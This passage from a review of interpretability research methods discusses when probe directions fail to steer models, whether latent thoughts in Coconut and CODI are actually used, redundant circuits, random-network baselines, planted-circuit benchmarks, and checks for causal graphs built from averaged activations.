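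The early results are less surprising given that the models had not yet learned to use the variable. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the answer score's AUROC rose from 0.524 early in training to 0.909 at the end. But steering still had no detectable effect at the end of training.

The study could still have missed a small effect. Its largest average effect from a standard push was 0.016, while a typical random push in the two largest models had an effect of about 0.03. Xun reports that stronger pushes did not help.

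Xun tested only one direction at one place in each case, and the tasks were narrow. A replication with two OLMo-2 models found a similar but weaker pattern. Xun defends the design as the most direct test of whether a direction that is good for reading is also good for steering. It is a fair test of that assumption, but the model may still use the variable even if steering has no effect. Suppose a layer stores an exact copy of the variable in one coordinate, which later layers never read, and a noisy copy in another, which later layers do read. A probe will rely almost entirely on the exact copy, and steering along that coordinate will do nothing.

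Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a more general account. They split the effect of a small push on a concept into three factors:

change in the concept's probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the push changes the model's output. Responsiveness is how easily the probability of the concept's words can move in the current context. Alignment is how far the change favors those words over others. When alignment is negative, the push suppresses the concept.

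In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions at a typical activation, about 1% of the total. Ordinary probe directions had only 38% more capacity than random ones. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the sensitive directions, steering improved by 17% to 118%, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell by 3%. Xun's results are therefore strong evidence against assuming that a probe's direction will steer the model, but not against steering in general.

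The nodes of a coarse graph are often probe scores or learned features, so the same caution applies to them. If steering a node changes nothing downstream, the causal arrow from that node may be false, or the researchers may have steered along the wrong direction in activation space.

### A search pattern the model didn't need

Some language models reason without writing. At each step they feed an internal vector, called a latent thought, back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. Researchers had found patterns in these vectors that looked like reasoning. In the model Coconut, latent thoughts seemed to represent several paths through a graph at once and then narrow them down. In the model CODI, they seemed to contain the intermediate results of arithmetic problems.

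Aswal and colleagues trained both kinds of model from GPT-2 Small, and a control that followed Coconut's training schedule but used learned placeholder tokens instead of fed-back vectors. The control showed the same narrowing on graph problems. On arithmetic, its placeholders matched correct intermediate results more often than CODI's thoughts did. The patterns therefore don't depend on the feedback mechanism they were supposed to reveal.

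The researchers then removed the thoughts, or the placeholders, and measured accuracy again.

| Model | Graph problems: intact | Graph problems: removed | Arithmetic: intact | Arithmetic: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, partly shuffled training stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Placeholder control | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

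Coconut's search pattern appeared on the graph problems, where removing the thoughts made almost no difference. On arithmetic, the thoughts mattered a lot, except in the shuffled version, which did better without them.

A model that doesn't need its thoughts might still use them when they are present, so Aswal and colleagues also patched them. They ran each model on a different problem and restored the thoughts from the original problem. On graph problems, this recovered almost none of the original answer, while restoring the prompt's activations recovered much of it. On arithmetic, restoring all the thoughts together worked better than any other patch in both Coconut models and CODI.

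In a last test, Aswal and colleagues took the part of each thought to which the model's error was most sensitive and multiplied it by up to 100. On graph problems, strongly amplifying this part changed Coconut's answers far more often than amplifying random directions by the same amount. They conclude that a thought's influence is a matter of degree. But multiplying part of a thought by 100 probably takes the model well outside its normal range, a risk they acknowledge, so the test is better evidence of what the thoughts could do than of what they normally do.

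### When either of two paths is enough

Interventions can also mislead when a model has more than one way to produce the same output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. The table compares this system with one whose output is 1 only if both copies are 1. X is 1 in the original run and 0 in the altered run.

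| Intervention | Output if either copy is enough | Output if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Set A to 0 in the original run | 1 (no change) | 0 |
| Set A and B to 0 in the original run | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 in the altered run | 1 | 0 (no change) |

If either A or B is enough, removing them one at a time suggests that neither matters. Restoring them one at a time is similarly misleading if both are needed. Researchers can detect such interactions by subtracting the sum of the separate effects from the joint effect. When either is enough, removing A or B alone has an effect of 0 and removing both has an effect of −1, so the difference is −1. It would be 0 if the effects added up.

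The usual test of a circuit is whether it still gives the right output after we remove everything else. In the first system, A alone, B alone, and A and B together all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle the choice, because A and B are equally small. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the output 1, but a circuit containing only B would output 0, so this rules out B alone. The same test on B rules out A alone, which leaves only the circuit that contains both. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

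Yavuz measured this problem in three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The models answered two-step riddles, such as one whose answer is Scar and intermediate step is Simba, the main character of *The Lion King*. For each riddle, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the question about the intermediate step. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

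Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested every one. A few neurons were often enough to change the preferred answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone.

This can happen without a hidden backup system, because the neurons' effects roughly added up and any subset with a large enough total could change the answer. Suppose the right answer leads by 4 points and each of the 12 neurons removes 1. Any five neurons are then enough, which gives 792 smallest sets, many pairs of which share no neurons. If the lead is 6.5 points, any seven neurons are enough. There are again 792 smallest sets, but any two of them share at least two neurons. So we should expect sets with no neurons in common mainly when the lead is small. Yavuz found such sets in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4 and in 4 of 13 cases with a larger lead, but chose this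 cutoff after seeing some of the results.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves a related result for language models. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with a model's size that very different sets of connections must produce nearly the same output, and the same prediction when the top answer has a clear lead. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in practice, different combinations of search method and score find different parts of the known circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John, and no combination finds all of it.

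### Comparing a model with random copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of the fish that seemed to respond to human emotions. The researchers had tested so many places that some appeared to respond by chance, and the result disappeared when they corrected for the number of tests.

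Language models need a further comparison. The paper recommends running the whole analysis again on B copies of the network with random weights, and calculating

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

In one of the paper's examples, the researchers averaged the activations of BERT, an older language model, over the tokens in each of 1,000 movie-review texts and trained probes to tell positive texts from negative ones. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer's advantage over 100 random copies of BERT was statistically significant. A random network still turns "awful" and "wonderful" into different vectors, and a probe can find traces of them in the average. BERT may well represent sentiment, and its later layers did somewhat better than the random copies, but the accuracy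 of these probes doesn't establish that it does.

The comparison can be more selective. In another example, the researchers kept Pythia-160M's word vectors and randomized only the layers above them. Probes on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in places' map locations. Probes on the output of the random layers explained 38%, and probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than those on the random ones. Researchers can also randomize a single block of layers, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained model, depending on which explanation they want to rule out.

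An arrow can pass such a test without being causal. Li and colleagues' graph of attention heads did well in a comparison with a random model, but it is still based on correlations.

### Models with a planted circuit

Nobody knows the complete circuit behind any behavior of an ordinary language model, so some researchers build models around a circuit they choose. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 such small transformers for *InterpBench*. Most began as short programs that a compiler called Tracr turned into transformer weights. Compiled models are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero, so Gupta and colleagues trained new transformers to behave like the compiled ones, even under intervention. During training, they copied activations from a run on one input into a run on another, in both models, and penalized any difference between the two models' outputs. They also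 replaced activations outside the planted circuit and penalized any change in the output.

On 16 of these models, ACDC, a method that removes connections and keeps only those that matter, clearly beat a method that learns which whole components to switch off. The gradient approximation described earlier did poorly, but a version that averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts did about as well as ACDC.

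Tan and colleagues extended the benchmark and trained a neural network to recognize circuits. They trained it on 25 cases and tested it on 16 others, where its median AUROC was 0.946. AUROC can be this high even when many of the selected connections are false, because planted circuits typically contain only about 6% of a model's connections. When the network could select no more connections than the true circuit has, its median precision was 0.53 and its median recall 0.46. In a model with 260 possible connections, 15 of them real, it would find about 7 real ones and 6 false ones. ACDC and the plain gradient approximation had better precision and recall, even though their AUROC was slightly lower.

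Two methods that search for small subnetworks preserved a model's behavior better than Tan and colleagues' network did, but neither was clearly better at finding the model's circuit, as measured by how well it ranked the planted connections.

These benchmarks are probably easier than real models because they lack backup paths. Gupta and colleagues trained the components outside the circuit not to affect the answer, which removes those paths but makes the answer key reliable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also notes concerns that results on artificial models may not transfer to naturally trained ones.

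### What authors should state

Two position papers from 2026 call for researchers to explain more fully how their evidence supports a causal claim. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) illustrates the practical need with two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behavior and a third that found both partly correct.

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) want researchers to specify the quantity they want to measure, the interventions that define it, and all the explanations that their evidence cannot distinguish. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests. A probe that predicts refusal shows only that a layer contains information about refusal. An intervention on that layer that changes the refusal rate shows that the layer can affect refusal on the prompts tested, but not that it contains the only mechanism or that the effect will hold for new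 attacks. A claim about what would have made the model refuse a particular prompt needs evidence about that prompt.

Authors who present a graph of token averages might specify that it predicts the effect of adding the same vector to every token, so readers know it doesn't predict the effect of changing only one token.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a fixed format for papers. Authors should state in the abstract whether their claim is causal and, if so, what method supports it. In the main text, they should number their assumptions and give the evidence for each. They should test each core assumption, show how the conclusions depend on it, or say what finding would count against it. They should also discuss what would change if the assumptions failed. In activation patching, for example, authors typically assume that their components include every relevant path, that the patch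 doesn't activate a normally unused path, and that their score measures the behavior they care about.

Lin and Liu looked for such a section in 30 papers and found none. However, the people who classified these papers saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they could not know what the main texts contained. A smaller audit of ten papers included the main texts and also found no dedicated section, though six of the ten discussed some assumptions. Lin and Liu concede that a required section could become boilerplate, but a written assumption still gives reviewers something specific to challenge.

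### Four checks for a coarse graph

Suppose researchers have averaged activations over tokens and drawn a graph with 200 arrows between features in several layers. They can first delete every arrow that is impossible in the architecture, such as one between two features read from the same point in one layer. They can then repeat the analysis at a finer grain, using averages over sentences and finally single tokens. If an arrow disappears or reverses, its presence or direction depended on the averaging. An arrow that remains may still come from a shared cause, since the topic of a text affects single tokens too.

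The most informative check is to test the graph's arrows in the network itself. The researchers could pick 50 arrows at random, along with 50 pairs of features that have no arrow but could have one. In each pair, they would replace the earlier feature's value at one token with its value from another text and see whether the later feature changes. If it changes for 40 of the arrows but also for 38 of the other pairs, the graph adds almost nothing to what the wiring already showed was possible. They should also compare the size of each change with the graph's prediction, and change some features together in case one path can compensate for another. To tell direct links from indirect ones, they have to patch only the connection between the two features.

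Researchers should also repeat the whole analysis on a randomized model, including any score they use to judge the graph. This would be especially useful for the concept graphs of Meherab and colleagues. Their causal fidelity score favors well-connected features, so a graph fitted to a random network might get a similar score.

Finally, they can **try the method on a model with a planted circuit**, averaging its activations in the same way. The methods in the benchmarks above used interventions or gradients and still made many mistakes, so a method that uses only correlations between averages would probably make more. If it can't recover 15 planted connections in a small transformer, we have little reason to trust the 200 arrows it draws in a large one. Success would be weaker evidence than failure, because a large model is likely to contain backup paths that the planted circuits lack.
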